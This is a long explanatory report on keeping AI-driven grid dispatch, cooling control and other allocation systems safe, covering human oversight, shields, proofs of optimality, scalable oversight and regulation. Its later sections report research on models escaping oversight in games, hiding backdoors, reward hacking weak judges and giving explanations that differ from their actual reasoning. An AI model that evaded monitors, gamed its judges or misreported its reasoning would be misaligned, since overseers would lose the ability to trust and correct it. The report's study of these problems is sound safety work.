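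The group with ranked alarms and paper instructions rated its instructions slightly more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. Ratings are weak evidence about safety, because people may like a tool that doesn't help them, but these give no sign that the AI assistant was an obvious improvement. Most of the participants were master's students, with an average age of 25, and experienced operators might respond differently.

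In *Managing the unexpected*, a later article about the same experiment, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs that an operator would fail to deal with an alarm. They used records that many plants already keep, such as how quickly operators react and how many alarms they silence. If such signs prove reliable, a control room could send help before the operator makes a serious mistake.

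The best evidence about over-reliance currently comes from aviation, tutoring and other fields. It is good enough to reject the assumption that a trained person will usually notice a wrong recommendation, but a grid company can't use it to work out what percentage of wrong recommendations its own operators would catch.

### Can a rule for human oversight do harm?

Many laws require a person to take part in automated decisions as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

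Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. For example, police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail.

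The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that officials who believe a human check will catch mistakes may approve an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm fails, the person checking it takes the blame. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation and said the technology hadn't failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

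Green also finds a contradiction in a ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court. The court let judges consult a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have given the same sentence without the program. There is no reason for judges to consult a program that may not change their decisions.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that its quality varies widely. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that in some experiments people do better when they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. A grid operator, unlike a judge, can also test a proposed action in a simulator before taking it.

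This reply justifies improving oversight, but not a rule that only requires a person to be present. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green therefore wants government agencies to show evidence that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned human oversight works, then get public approval before using it. Under such a rule, before using Samagra Vedika to cancel ration cards, Telangana would have had to show that officials could spot when someone had been wrongly identified as a car owner.

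### What a supervisor needs

Faas and colleagues cite a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. In a control room, meeting these requirements depends on five practical conditions.

A supervisor needs time to catch a bad decision. GridOptions gives operators hours to think because it works from forecasts. For faster decisions, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes an assistant, proposed by RTE researchers, that warns the operator in advance when its confidence in its own action is low. This helps only if the assistant's confidence is low when it is wrong, since otherwise it gives no warning.

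Supervisors also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. If the program and the operator both rely on a faulty gauge on a tank, a second gauge or a colleague who looks inside could reveal the mistake. Before the 2003 blackout, operators received independent information by telephone, but they gave more weight to their screens, which showed no alarms.

Operators with the authority to stop a plant also need permission to be wrong. Suppose stopping the plant costs $50,000, and an operator sees a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost $2 million. Stopping is the right choice, because it avoids an expected loss of $200,000. But nine times out of ten there would have been no accident, and the stop will look like a waste of money. If the company criticises operators for those stops, they will learn to wait.

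Drills should include mistakes by the software as well as equipment failures. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises in which an AI system makes deliberate errors and operators try to find them by comparing its conclusions with other data. If operators catch 12 of 20 planted errors, managers have a rough measure of how well human supervision works. They could then add a checklist and repeat the drill. The idea still needs testing, and operators may be more alert in a drill than on an ordinary night shift.

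Finally, the supervisor needs a safe fallback after rejecting a decision. A driverless truck can stop, but a grid must stay balanced, so switching off the dispatch program leaves the operator to balance it. The fallback may be the last safe schedule, a simpler program or a deliberate local power cut. Joint US-Canadian investigators of the 2003 blackout concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last line failed could have prevented the wider collapse. But an operator would have had to order that cut while the alarm screen showed nothing wrong.

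## What limits can be built into the system itself?

A limit built into software works even if nobody in the control room notices a problem. Engineers can restrict which actions a program may take, constrain the calculation that picks one, have the chosen action checked automatically before it reaches the equipment, or have a simpler program take over when something goes wrong.

### Limits on actions

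Suppose a program may set a power plant's output anywhere between 50 and 100 MW, but may change it by no more than 5 MW every five minutes. The plant is producing 80 MW when a faulty forecast makes the program call for a cut to 50 MW. The grid would lose 30 MW at once without the limit on speed, but with it, an operator who spots the mistake after seven minutes finds the plant still producing 70 MW.

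The same limit does harm when the grid needs a sudden change, for example after a power line fails. Similarly, in RAND's simulated grid, restricting AI-enabled players to small changes prevented both the worst and the best outcomes.

Limits on actions are easy to enforce because a program only has to compare the proposed setting with the permitted range. Limits on outcomes, such as keeping a room below 27°C, are harder to enforce because the temperature depends on the weather and the equipment as well as the setting. The program has to predict the temperature, and the prediction may be wrong.

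An operator can also forbid whole kinds of action. An opinion article, T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*, proposes letting AI act without a person approving each action only to isolate faults and restore supply, in cases approved in advance and with a person able to override it. The article also proposes banning full autonomy in any system connected to North America's high-voltage grid.

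### Constraints inside the optimiser

An optimiser can treat a limit as a strict constraint or as a penalty. Suppose a power line is at its limit, and each extra MWh sent over it would save $30 by replacing power from a more expensive plant. If the penalty is $25 for each MWh above the limit, the optimiser will overload the line, because it still saves $5 per MWh. If the limit is a constraint, the optimiser won't overload the line, however large the saving. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for AI agents, and adds that an instruction in a prompt isn't an enforceable constraint either.

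Strict constraints can leave no solution, for instance when demand is higher than the power lines can deliver. Someone has to decide, preferably in advance, which limit to relax or whose supply to cut.

Grid operators also plan for breakdowns. Under the single-failure rule, known as N-1, the grid must stay within its limits after losing any one major component, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant. Suppose a city needs 150 MW. Two identical lines, each limited to 100 MW, can bring in power at $20 per MWh, and power from a local plant costs $50 per MWh. The lines could carry 75 MW each, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 150 MW. The operator therefore brings in only 100 MW and buys the other 50 MW locally.

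This costs $4,500 an hour instead of $3,000. The extra $1,500 pays for the ability to survive a failure, though someone who saw both lines half empty might think the operator was wasting it. If each line could safely carry 120 MW for 15 minutes and the local plant could raise its output by 20 MW in that time, the operator could safely bring in 120 MW and save some of that money.

A grid with 200 lines has 200 possible single-line failures but 19,900 pairs of failures, so covering every pair would take far more calculation and usually much more spare capacity. A rule that covers single failures also depends on what counts as one, because one faulty line can make many data centres disconnect together, as happened in July 2024.

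### Proving how wrong a learned model can be

A learned model can estimate a dispatch much faster than an optimiser can calculate one, but its answer may violate the grid's limits. Testing the model on thousands of examples can't rule out a bad answer on an untested one. *Formal verification* mathematically proves an upper limit on the model's error for every input in a stated range.

For example, suppose a tiny model estimates the flow on a line as

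flow = 2 × max(0, demand − 70) − max(0, demand − 90)

and demand can be anywhere from 80 to 120 MW. The first part is never more than 100, and the second never subtracts less than 0, so the estimate can't exceed 100 MW. This proof is cautious, because the two parts can't reach those values at the same demand. The highest estimate is really 70 MW. If the line's limit were 90 MW, this simple proof would fail even though the model never breaks the limit, and the verifier would have to do a more detailed calculation.

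Models of real grids have far more parts. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes a way to train models so that their worst errors are smaller and easier to bound. On a 57-node grid, the method eliminated all violations of line limits. On a 793-node grid, it reduced the worst voltage violation from 53 times the normal voltage to 35 per cent of it. That is still serious, because grids usually keep voltage within about 10 per cent of normal, and according to the paper it may be too large for the method to be widely used.

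Verification gets harder as grids grow, and large real grids have thousands of nodes. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses learned models to judge whether a grid will remain stable. It relies on formal proofs for small systems but on tests for medium-sized ones.

Even a complete proof covers only the stated range of inputs and the grid as the equations describe it. If demand falls outside that range, or someone has entered a line's limit incorrectly, the guarantee does not apply.

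### How a shield handles an overloaded line

A safety shield is a separate program that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces any that would break a safety condition. The check doesn't depend on how the controller chose the action, so a shield can supervise a learned model that nobody can interpret.

Suppose a town is about to need 150 MW. A local plant produces 45 MW, and the rest comes over a line that can carry at most 100 MW. A learned controller proposes cutting the local plant's output to 42 MW because its power is expensive. The shield calculates that the line would then have to carry 150 − 42 = 108 MW, so it rejects the proposal and looks for a replacement. To allow for small errors, it accepts only flows of up to 98 MW.

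| Local plant | Predicted flow on the line | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 42 MW (controller's proposal) | 108 MW | Reject |
| 45 MW (no change) | 105 MW | Reject |
| 50 MW | 100 MW | Reject, too little margin |
| 52 MW | 98 MW | Accept |

The shield adjusts the proposal to 52 MW, the smallest change that meets the condition. If local power costs $30 per MWh more, the extra 10 MW costs $300 an hour. A shield that blocked the controller's proposal without replacing it would still have let the line overload.

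If the demand forecast is 10 MW too low, the town needs 160 MW. With the local plant at 52 MW, the line carries 108 MW, so the shield has allowed an overload it was meant to prevent. The limit itself can also be wrong. On a hot, still day the air cools the line less, so the line may be able to carry only 90 MW safely, while the shield is still set to 100 MW.

A larger margin protects against such errors, but in this example each extra megawatt of margin costs $30 an hour. Measuring the line's actual flow and temperature is often a better safeguard, particularly if the controller and the shield use the same forecast. As a last resort, automatic protection can disconnect an overloaded line, though its power then moves to other lines and may overload them.

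### Testing a shield on a simulated grid

In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Contestants submit a program that must keep a simulated grid running, for example by switching lines or changing power plants' output. Learned controllers can do well in normal conditions but often fail after rare breakdowns or on unfamiliar grids, according to Malik (2026) in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*.

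Malik used the competitions' simulator to test whether a shield would help. The controllers learned by trying actions and receiving rewards for good results, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step, a controller could disconnect one line or do nothing. The shield simulated the next step and blocked any action that would load a line above 98 per cent of its limit. According to the paper's appendix, it then replaced the blocked action with doing nothing.

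Each of the stress test's 20 runs began with a forced line failure and lasted up to 200 steps. Malik compared an ordinary learned controller, the same type with a shield, and a shielded two-level design in which the upper level chooses a general strategy and the lower level carries it out.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Average actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
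| Ordinary | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

With the shield, the ordinary controller survived about three times as long, but peak loading still reached 114 per cent. This contradicts Malik's description of the shield as a hard guarantee that holds however bad the controller is. The guarantee probably failed because doing nothing can also be unsafe after a line fails, as it was in the town example.

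The two-level controller did best, but its shield blocked only one action in every four runs. The stress test didn't include this controller without its shield, so most of the improvement may have come from the controller itself.

Malik then tried the controllers on a larger grid with 59 lines, without retraining them. All of them lasted the full 200 steps. The shield lowered the two-level controller's peak loading from 98 to 87 per cent, but the ordinary controller did almost as well without a shield, at 88 per cent. Malik doesn't report any forced line failures in this test, so it shows little about emergencies on a large grid.

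The shield also made its predictions with the simulator's own model of the grid, which a real shield couldn't do, so the tests couldn't show what happens when the shield's model is wrong. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute for the simulator's model. The preprint is unfinished and still contains a note about inserting the charts, so its results need independent confirmation.

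### Switching to a simpler controller

A shield replaces one action at a time. If the controller itself becomes unreliable, a monitor can hand control to a simpler program that engineers understand and have tested.

The monitor must hand over control early enough for the simpler program to keep the system within its limit. Suppose a computer room must stay below 27°C, its temperature is rising by half a degree a minute, and the simpler program needs four minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must switch by 25°C, because the room will warm by another 2°C before the rise stops.

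A monitor can also react before anything goes wrong. Al-Refai and colleagues describe safety standards under which designers define the conditions a system is built for and make it switch to a safe fallback outside them. A cooling controller trained at outdoor temperatures of up to 35°C could switch to its fallback at 36°C, even if the computer room is still cool. If the conditions are too narrow, though, the fallback will run most of the time and the company will gain little from the learned controller.

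### Google's data-centre cooling

Google was early to combine all these kinds of limit. In 2016 its AI company DeepMind used neural networks to recommend settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in a data centre. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommendations would stay within the operating limits. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, report that the system consistently cut cooling energy by 40 per cent in tests at a live data centre.

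Staff had to carry out the recommendations themselves, and found that this took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described this as effectively handing control to the algorithm, though Google said its operators still supervised the system.

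*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that collected data from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted the effects of possible actions. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain and checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

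If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched away from it, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment. Operators could also return to the ordinary rules at any time. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range at first, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety.

The system's energy efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30 per cent better nine months later. This doesn't show that direct control saved less than the earlier recommendations, because the two sets of results were measured using different comparisons. All these figures come from the company that built the system, and Gamble and Gao don't say how often the safety checks intervened.

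### Later tests in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provided stronger evidence. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested a similar system at a university and a commercial building for three months each. Their methods included alternating daily between the learned controller and Trane's ordinary one, and comparing hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

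At each step, the program considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action limits. Several neural networks predicted the results of each combination, and the program was more cautious when they disagreed. It rejected a combination unless

average prediction + α × disagreement ≤ limit

where α sets how cautious the program is. Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 8°C, and α is 1. A combination with an average prediction of 7.6°C passes if the disagreement is 0.3°C, but fails if it is 0.5°C. The program usually chose the combination that passed with the best energy score, but sometimes tried another to learn more.

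The system had 59 limits on its actions, which it could guarantee. It also had 24 limits on outcomes, which it could meet reliably only if its predictions were right. It met these outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did. Its predictions depended on sensors, which sometimes drifted, got stuck or gave impossible readings.

The building managers could easily say whether a particular situation broke a limit, but they found it hard to list every limit in advance. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the learned controller with no permitted action. In other cases, they stopped it from taking sensible actions that the ordinary controller took. The team then had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary.

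These tests are good evidence that a learned controller can save energy within limits, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that they were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) does, and lists it among a few real deployments, alongside a gas-turbine controller and a Canadian telecoms company's cooling system.

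Broader lists of safeguards have less evidence to support them. Rana's *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure* presents AAIGF-E, a 2026 framework with 111 controls for AI on North America's high-voltage grid. Rana offers pilot assessments to utilities but doesn't report that any utility has used the framework.

### What safety limits leave open

All these designs prevent only the harms that someone has written down. Suppose a shortage leaves 60 MW for two districts that need 50 MW each. A program could give one district 50 MW and the other 10 MW, or give each 20 MW and leave 20 MW unused. A shield that checks only for overloaded lines would accept either allocation, because neither overloads a line.

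A shield can even cause unfairness. If it has to cut off some customers and always chooses the cut that needs the fewest switches, the same district may lose power every time.

Extra limits can deal with part of this problem. To catch waste, a simple optimiser could solve the same problem as the learned controller, and the shield could reject any schedule that costs over 5 per cent more. If the optimiser finds a schedule for $4,500, the learned controller's schedule may cost at most $4,725. This stops the learned controller from being much worse than the simple one, but both may be far from the best. (A certificate for a solution's cost can help to measure that gap.)

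Fairness can also become a constraint once people agree on a definition. A rule that each district gets at least 40 per cent of what it needs would guarantee each one 20 MW. The program could then no longer split the power 50–10, but could still split it 40–20 or leave 20 MW unused. Dai and colleagues distinguish fairness criteria from structural limits such as a line's capacity, which engineers can measure. No one can determine by measurement whether 40 per cent is a fair minimum.

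Some limits protect people without requiring a complete definition of fairness. Telangana cancelled 1.86 million ration cards. It could have made its software unable to cancel a card until an official had visited the household. If officials could make 100 visits a day, that many cancellations would have taken about 51 years, so the state would have had to hire many more officials or cancel far fewer cards.

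## Can a decision be checked by someone who could not have made it?

A clerk who has never studied optimisation can prove that the two-plant dispatch is the cheapest possible if given one number. Demand is 150 MW. Plant A offers up to 100 MW at $20 per MWh, and plant B offers up to 100 MW at $50. The proposed dispatch takes 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, and costs $4,500 an hour.

The number the clerk needs is a trial price, *p*. If both plants sold their power at that price for an hour, they would receive 150*p* between them, however they split the work. Their revenue is equal to their costs plus their profits, so

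cost ≥ 150*p* − the most A could earn at *p* − the most B could earn at *p*

| Trial price | Revenue | Most A could earn | Most B could earn | Cost is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $50 | $7,500 | $3,000 | $0 | $4,500 |
| $60 | $9,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |

At $50, the minimum equals the cost of the proposed dispatch, so no other dispatch can be cheaper. The minimums at the other two prices are also valid lower bounds on cost, but weaker ones.

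No trial price can give a minimum above the true lowest cost, so a bad price can't make an expensive dispatch look optimal. The clerk therefore doesn't have to trust whoever chose the price, which could come from a secret program or an untrusted AI agent.

Certificates of this kind can still be checked when the problem is large. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the checking time grows only in proportion to the amount of data in the problem.

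### Why on-off choices make proofs harder

Suppose B also costs $1,000 to start. A can't meet demand alone, so the grid still needs B, and the cheapest dispatch now costs $5,500. But the best trial price, $60, proves only that the cost is at least $5,000. At that price A could earn $4,000 and B nothing, because B's $1,000 profit on energy would only cover its startup cost. Every other price gives a lower minimum.

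Closing the remaining $500 gap requires a proof that covers two cases, B off and B on. If B is off, no dispatch can meet demand. If B is on, starting it costs $1,000 and the $50 price implies that the energy costs at least $4,500, so the total is at least $5,500.

With more plants, a solver like EUPHEMIA rules out whole groups of on-off combinations at once, and a proof that its answer is the best one has to justify ruling out each group. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) distinguishes checking that a solution obeys the constraints, which is easy, from checking that it is the best one, which means going through many branches of the search.

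If the solver stops before it has examined both cases, the checker has a dispatch that costs $5,500 and a proof that no dispatch can cost less than $5,000. The optimality gap is $500, or about 9 per cent of the cost, even though no cheaper dispatch exists.

A result that a solver labels "optimal" may be slightly worse than the best possible one. *Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers* (2026) used the commercial solver Gurobi at its default setting, which accepts a gap of up to 0.01 per cent. On a schedule that costs $10 million, that is up to $1,000, which hardly matters to consumers but could determine which of two nearly equal plants runs.

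### How a solver can record its proof

A gap reported by a solver is only as reliable as the solver. Most solvers round numbers as they calculate, and *A proof system for certifying symmetry and optimality reasoning in integer programming* (2023) mentions recurring reports of incorrect results. A solver can record the justification for each of its conclusions, and a much simpler program can then check the record. This avoids having to prove that the solver itself contains no errors, which is impractical for such a complicated program.

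*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a solver that can do this. Its record contains the problem in exact fractions, the solution, and a list of steps that prove how good the solution is. Each step uses one of three kinds of argument:

- **Combining limits.** If A can supply at most 100 MW and demand is 150 MW, B must supply at least 50 MW.
- **Rounding.** If every plant supplies 40 MW, meeting demand takes at least 3.75 plants, so it takes at least four.
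- **Splitting into cases.** B is either off or on, and the proof covers both.

The record uses a format from *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) that is simple enough for people who aren't experts on solvers to write their own checker.

However, the record leaves out part of the solver's work. Before searching, a solver simplifies the problem, for example by removing a plant that could never be worth using. SCIP's proof of optimality covers only the simplified problem. If the simplification removed a useful plant by mistake, the record could prove only that a schedule is the best of those that don't use that plant. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) shows how to check the simplification when every decision is yes or no, but this doesn't cover decisions about a power plant's output, which can take any value within its range.

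Exact solving is also slow. SCIP's developers tested its exact version on a standard collection of problems with a two-hour limit. The exact version solved 161 runs, while the ordinary version solved 342, and the exact version took about ten times as long. Europe's day-ahead auction allows only 30 minutes for the whole calculation. The slowdown varies greatly between problems, though, and the test wasn't designed to represent electricity markets.

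A proof can also be too large to check. Looney, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory*, studied a mathematical problem that an earlier version of exact SCIP had solved in about five days without recording a proof. The proof would have taken up more than a terabyte, too much for the checker. They split the problem into 38 parts, which reduced the proofs to 14 gigabytes, and checked them all. A power schedule may be harder to split, because how a plant runs in the morning affects what it can do in the evening.

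Rewriting a problem in a different form can sometimes make a short proof possible. In *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning* (2026), a checker used a list of prices to confirm the best solution to a benchmark problem, even though it involved whole-number choices. The checker went through 245,505 possible groups and tested 14,981 price inequalities without using the solver.

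### Checking a model that an AI agent has rewritten

AI agents can now rewrite an optimisation problem to make it easier to solve. This is risky, because the easiest way to make a problem faster to solve is to drop one of its constraints. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for such changes. It accepts a rewritten problem only when given a proof that every permitted solution to either version can be turned into a permitted solution to the other that is at least as good.

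In one example, goods have to pass through two links, which cost 1 and 2 to open. An agent replaces the two decisions with a single decision to open both for 3. The original also allowed someone to open only one link, but that would waste money, so losing the option does no harm.

RPX certified an agent's rewriting of all 240 problems in a standard collection. Each check took a median of 0.3 seconds, not counting the time to write the proof. In a separate test, RPX rejected all 12,544 faulty certificates.

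If an agent dropped plant A's 100 MW limit while rewriting the two-plant problem, RPX would reject the result, because a $3,000 dispatch in the new version would have no equivalent in the old one. But if the limit was already missing from the original, RPX could certify the new version even though both versions were wrong.

### Second solvers, simulations and replays

People can also test a dispatch without a formal proof. A second solver may expose a bug in the first, provided they don't share the faulty code. But if both read the same file, any mistakes in it will carry into both results. Two correct solvers may also give different answers, because several dispatches can cost the same.

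A physics simulation tests whether a dispatch would work, not whether it is the cheapest. Optimisers often use simplified equations for the grid, which may ignore the energy that power lines lose as heat. If the lines lose 2 per cent of the 150 MW, only 147 MW reaches consumers. A more detailed simulation would show the 3 MW shortfall, and could also show whether the voltage is too low somewhere.

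New Zealand goes further and lets outsiders rerun the market's calculation. The country's regulator, the Electricity Authority, publishes the code for a replica of the dispatch program. It also publishes the data from past dispatches, and according to its *SPD case files*, each file contains all the inputs and outputs for one run. An analyst can repeat a past calculation, or change one offer and see how the result would have changed.

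Robinson Bowmaker Paul's *vSPD audit opinion* (2019) reports that the replica passed every test in an outside audit. In some tests the replica produced a different dispatch from the original program, and the auditors had to check that both answers were equally good. The audit covered version 11.2 of the program's mathematical specification and left out a few functions, such as the handling of disconnected parts of the grid.

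A replica also has to be updated when the original changes. The market's dispatch program was due to move to version 16.0 of the specification on 23 June 2026, and the Electricity Authority's *Updates to the vectorised scheduling, pricing and dispatch model* (2026) warned that the replica would give different results until its own update, expected by 3 July.

Eschenbaum replayed Australia's dispatch with open-source code for the study of shared bidding software. In 3,956 comparisons with the official price, the median difference was $0.05 per MWh, and 97.2 per cent of the replayed prices were within $20. The replay is accurate enough to look for patterns across thousands of periods. But about 110 prices were wrong by more than $20, so a replay alone might not settle an argument about a single five-minute period.

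### A valid proof of the wrong problem

A proof covers only the objective, constraints and data in the file. Suppose a wind farm is producing 30 MW, but the file lists its output as zero. The optimiser orders all 150 MW from plants A and B, and the $50 price proves that this is the cheapest way to split the order between them. The grid then receives 180 MW when it needs only 150.

According to WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*, a fault at one forecasting company on 19 August 2025 made many Australian generating units appear to have no power available. The units kept producing, and the extra power pushed the grid's frequency above its normal range for a considerable time. The dispatch program could have caused this even if its calculations were correct, because the data it received was wrong.

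Mistakes in the data can affect prices as well. The Australian Energy Market Operator found that a wrong safety requirement in Western Australia in October 2023 had created apparent shortages, which led to high prices. In Ireland, SEMO's *(MN1) Notification of Manifest Error* (2026) reports that the price calculation had left out some instructions to wind farms for five and a half hours on 10 June. SEMO, the market operator, scheduled a recalculation. A recalculation can correct payments, but it can't change which plants ran.

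Dispatch software can also be missing constraints. New Zealand's June 2026 update included a temporary fix for battery dispatches that were physically impossible. The Electricity Authority's *Wholesale market arrangements for battery energy storage systems* proposes that by the end of 2027 the software should also account for how much energy each battery has stored. Until it does, a dispatch could be proved optimal and still require energy that a battery doesn't have, unless the battery's owner has been careful about what to offer.

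No proof can settle the choice of objective either, because the cheapest dispatch and the one with the lowest emissions could each have a valid certificate of optimality.

### Using AI to help judge a plan

For many decisions, such as whether to build a power line for 2040, nobody can write a proof. *Scalable oversight* is a group of methods intended to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, usually by using other AI systems.

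In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right. Suppose an agent recommends a new power line because it expects demand to grow by 3 per cent a year. A second agent replies that the forecast counts one data centre three times, because the owner applied for a connection at three sites. A planner can check this objection by looking up the three applications, even if they couldn't have made the forecast.

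A less demanding method is to ask a second AI system for a single critique of the first one's answer. Another is a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still. The chain fails if any step fails.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen. They had AI models play four games against each other, with one side trying to escape oversight. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. On this scale, a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games out of 11.

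| Game | What the weaker side has to do | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These figures assume the best number of steps in the chain. Debate's 51.7 per cent is much higher than the other results but barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The percentages come from curves fitted to the games, and the models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. The figures are a reason to doubt that supervision will keep working as the gap grows, but they can't be used to predict how often it would fail in a real organisation.

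The debates also gave some reason for hope, because more capable judges did better in them and more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judges.

### What the 2026 experiments found

The latest experiments suggest that debate can help people judge correctly, but not enough to be relied on alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with non-experts on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Participants were chosen so that about half started with the wrong general belief. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When several people judged the same debate and cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, which still left about one answer in three wrong.

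Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation based on tests of five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate helped the weaker judge in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's comments without checking them. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could test whether its critic and judge meet both conditions before relying on an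 AI critic.

Some judges may do better when AI systems work through their disagreements together than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the collaborative approach improved the weakest judges' results by an average of 6.3 per cent compared with debate, but slightly worsened those of stronger judges.

Debate may also help to train more honest systems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to solve mathematics problems and used a weaker model to judge its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised the best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. But in early trials the critic also exploited the judge, winning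 nearly every time by writing longer critiques, which the judge preferred. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

None of these experiments tested resource allocation. Dispatch would make a good test because a solver can compute the right answer. Researchers could remove a cheap plant from the list, as in the earlier example of plant C, and see whether an AI critic helps a planner notice that the dispatch costs $1,000 too much. A good result would still be weaker evidence about plans for 2040 than about dispatch, because no solver can compute the right answer for 2040.

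### Is an AI system's explanation good evidence?

An agent that proposes a plan will usually explain it, but the explanation may contain mistakes, and even a correct one may not describe how the agent reached its decision. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, for instance, the model worked through each problem out of the judge's view and then wrote a separate solution for the judge. When it trained without a critic, its solutions became more convincing to the judge but less often correct.

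One-sided explanations also performed poorly in the other experiments. Elasky and colleagues found that judges who heard a model defend its answer became more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of human participants who heard from a single AI adviser instead of a debate went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence that a plan is good, especially if training rewarded the system for persuading people.

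*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an AI system's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If each check misses a false claim half the time, and the checks are independent, a false claim has a one in 1,024 chance of passing ten of them. Such checks are hard to design for a claim about electricity demand in 2040.

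Many of an agent's smaller claims are easier to test, and its explanation can show people where to look. If the agent says it left out plant C because the plant is closed for repairs, a planner can phone the plant and ask.

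## What do laws and regulators require?

A law can require a company that automates allocation to tell its regulator about the program, test it beforehand, make sure someone can stop it, or keep records showing what happened. It can also leave these precautions to the company and make it pay for any harm, such as a blackout caused by a dispatch program that overloads a power line. Most rules on automated allocation combine some of these demands, and only a few mention AI.

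| Rule | Main demand | Who it applies to | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Testing, records and human oversight | Makers and users of certain AI systems | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU energy-market rules (REMIT) | Tested controls, records, notice to regulators | Companies that trade energy by algorithm | In force |
| NERC's reliability standards, North America | A grid that stays within its limits | Grid operators and owners of large plants | In force, with fines |
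| New York's order on AI | Disclosure | Utilities | First reports due in mid-November |
| Guidance from CISA and Ofgem | Advice on testing and oversight | Infrastructure and energy companies | Voluntary |
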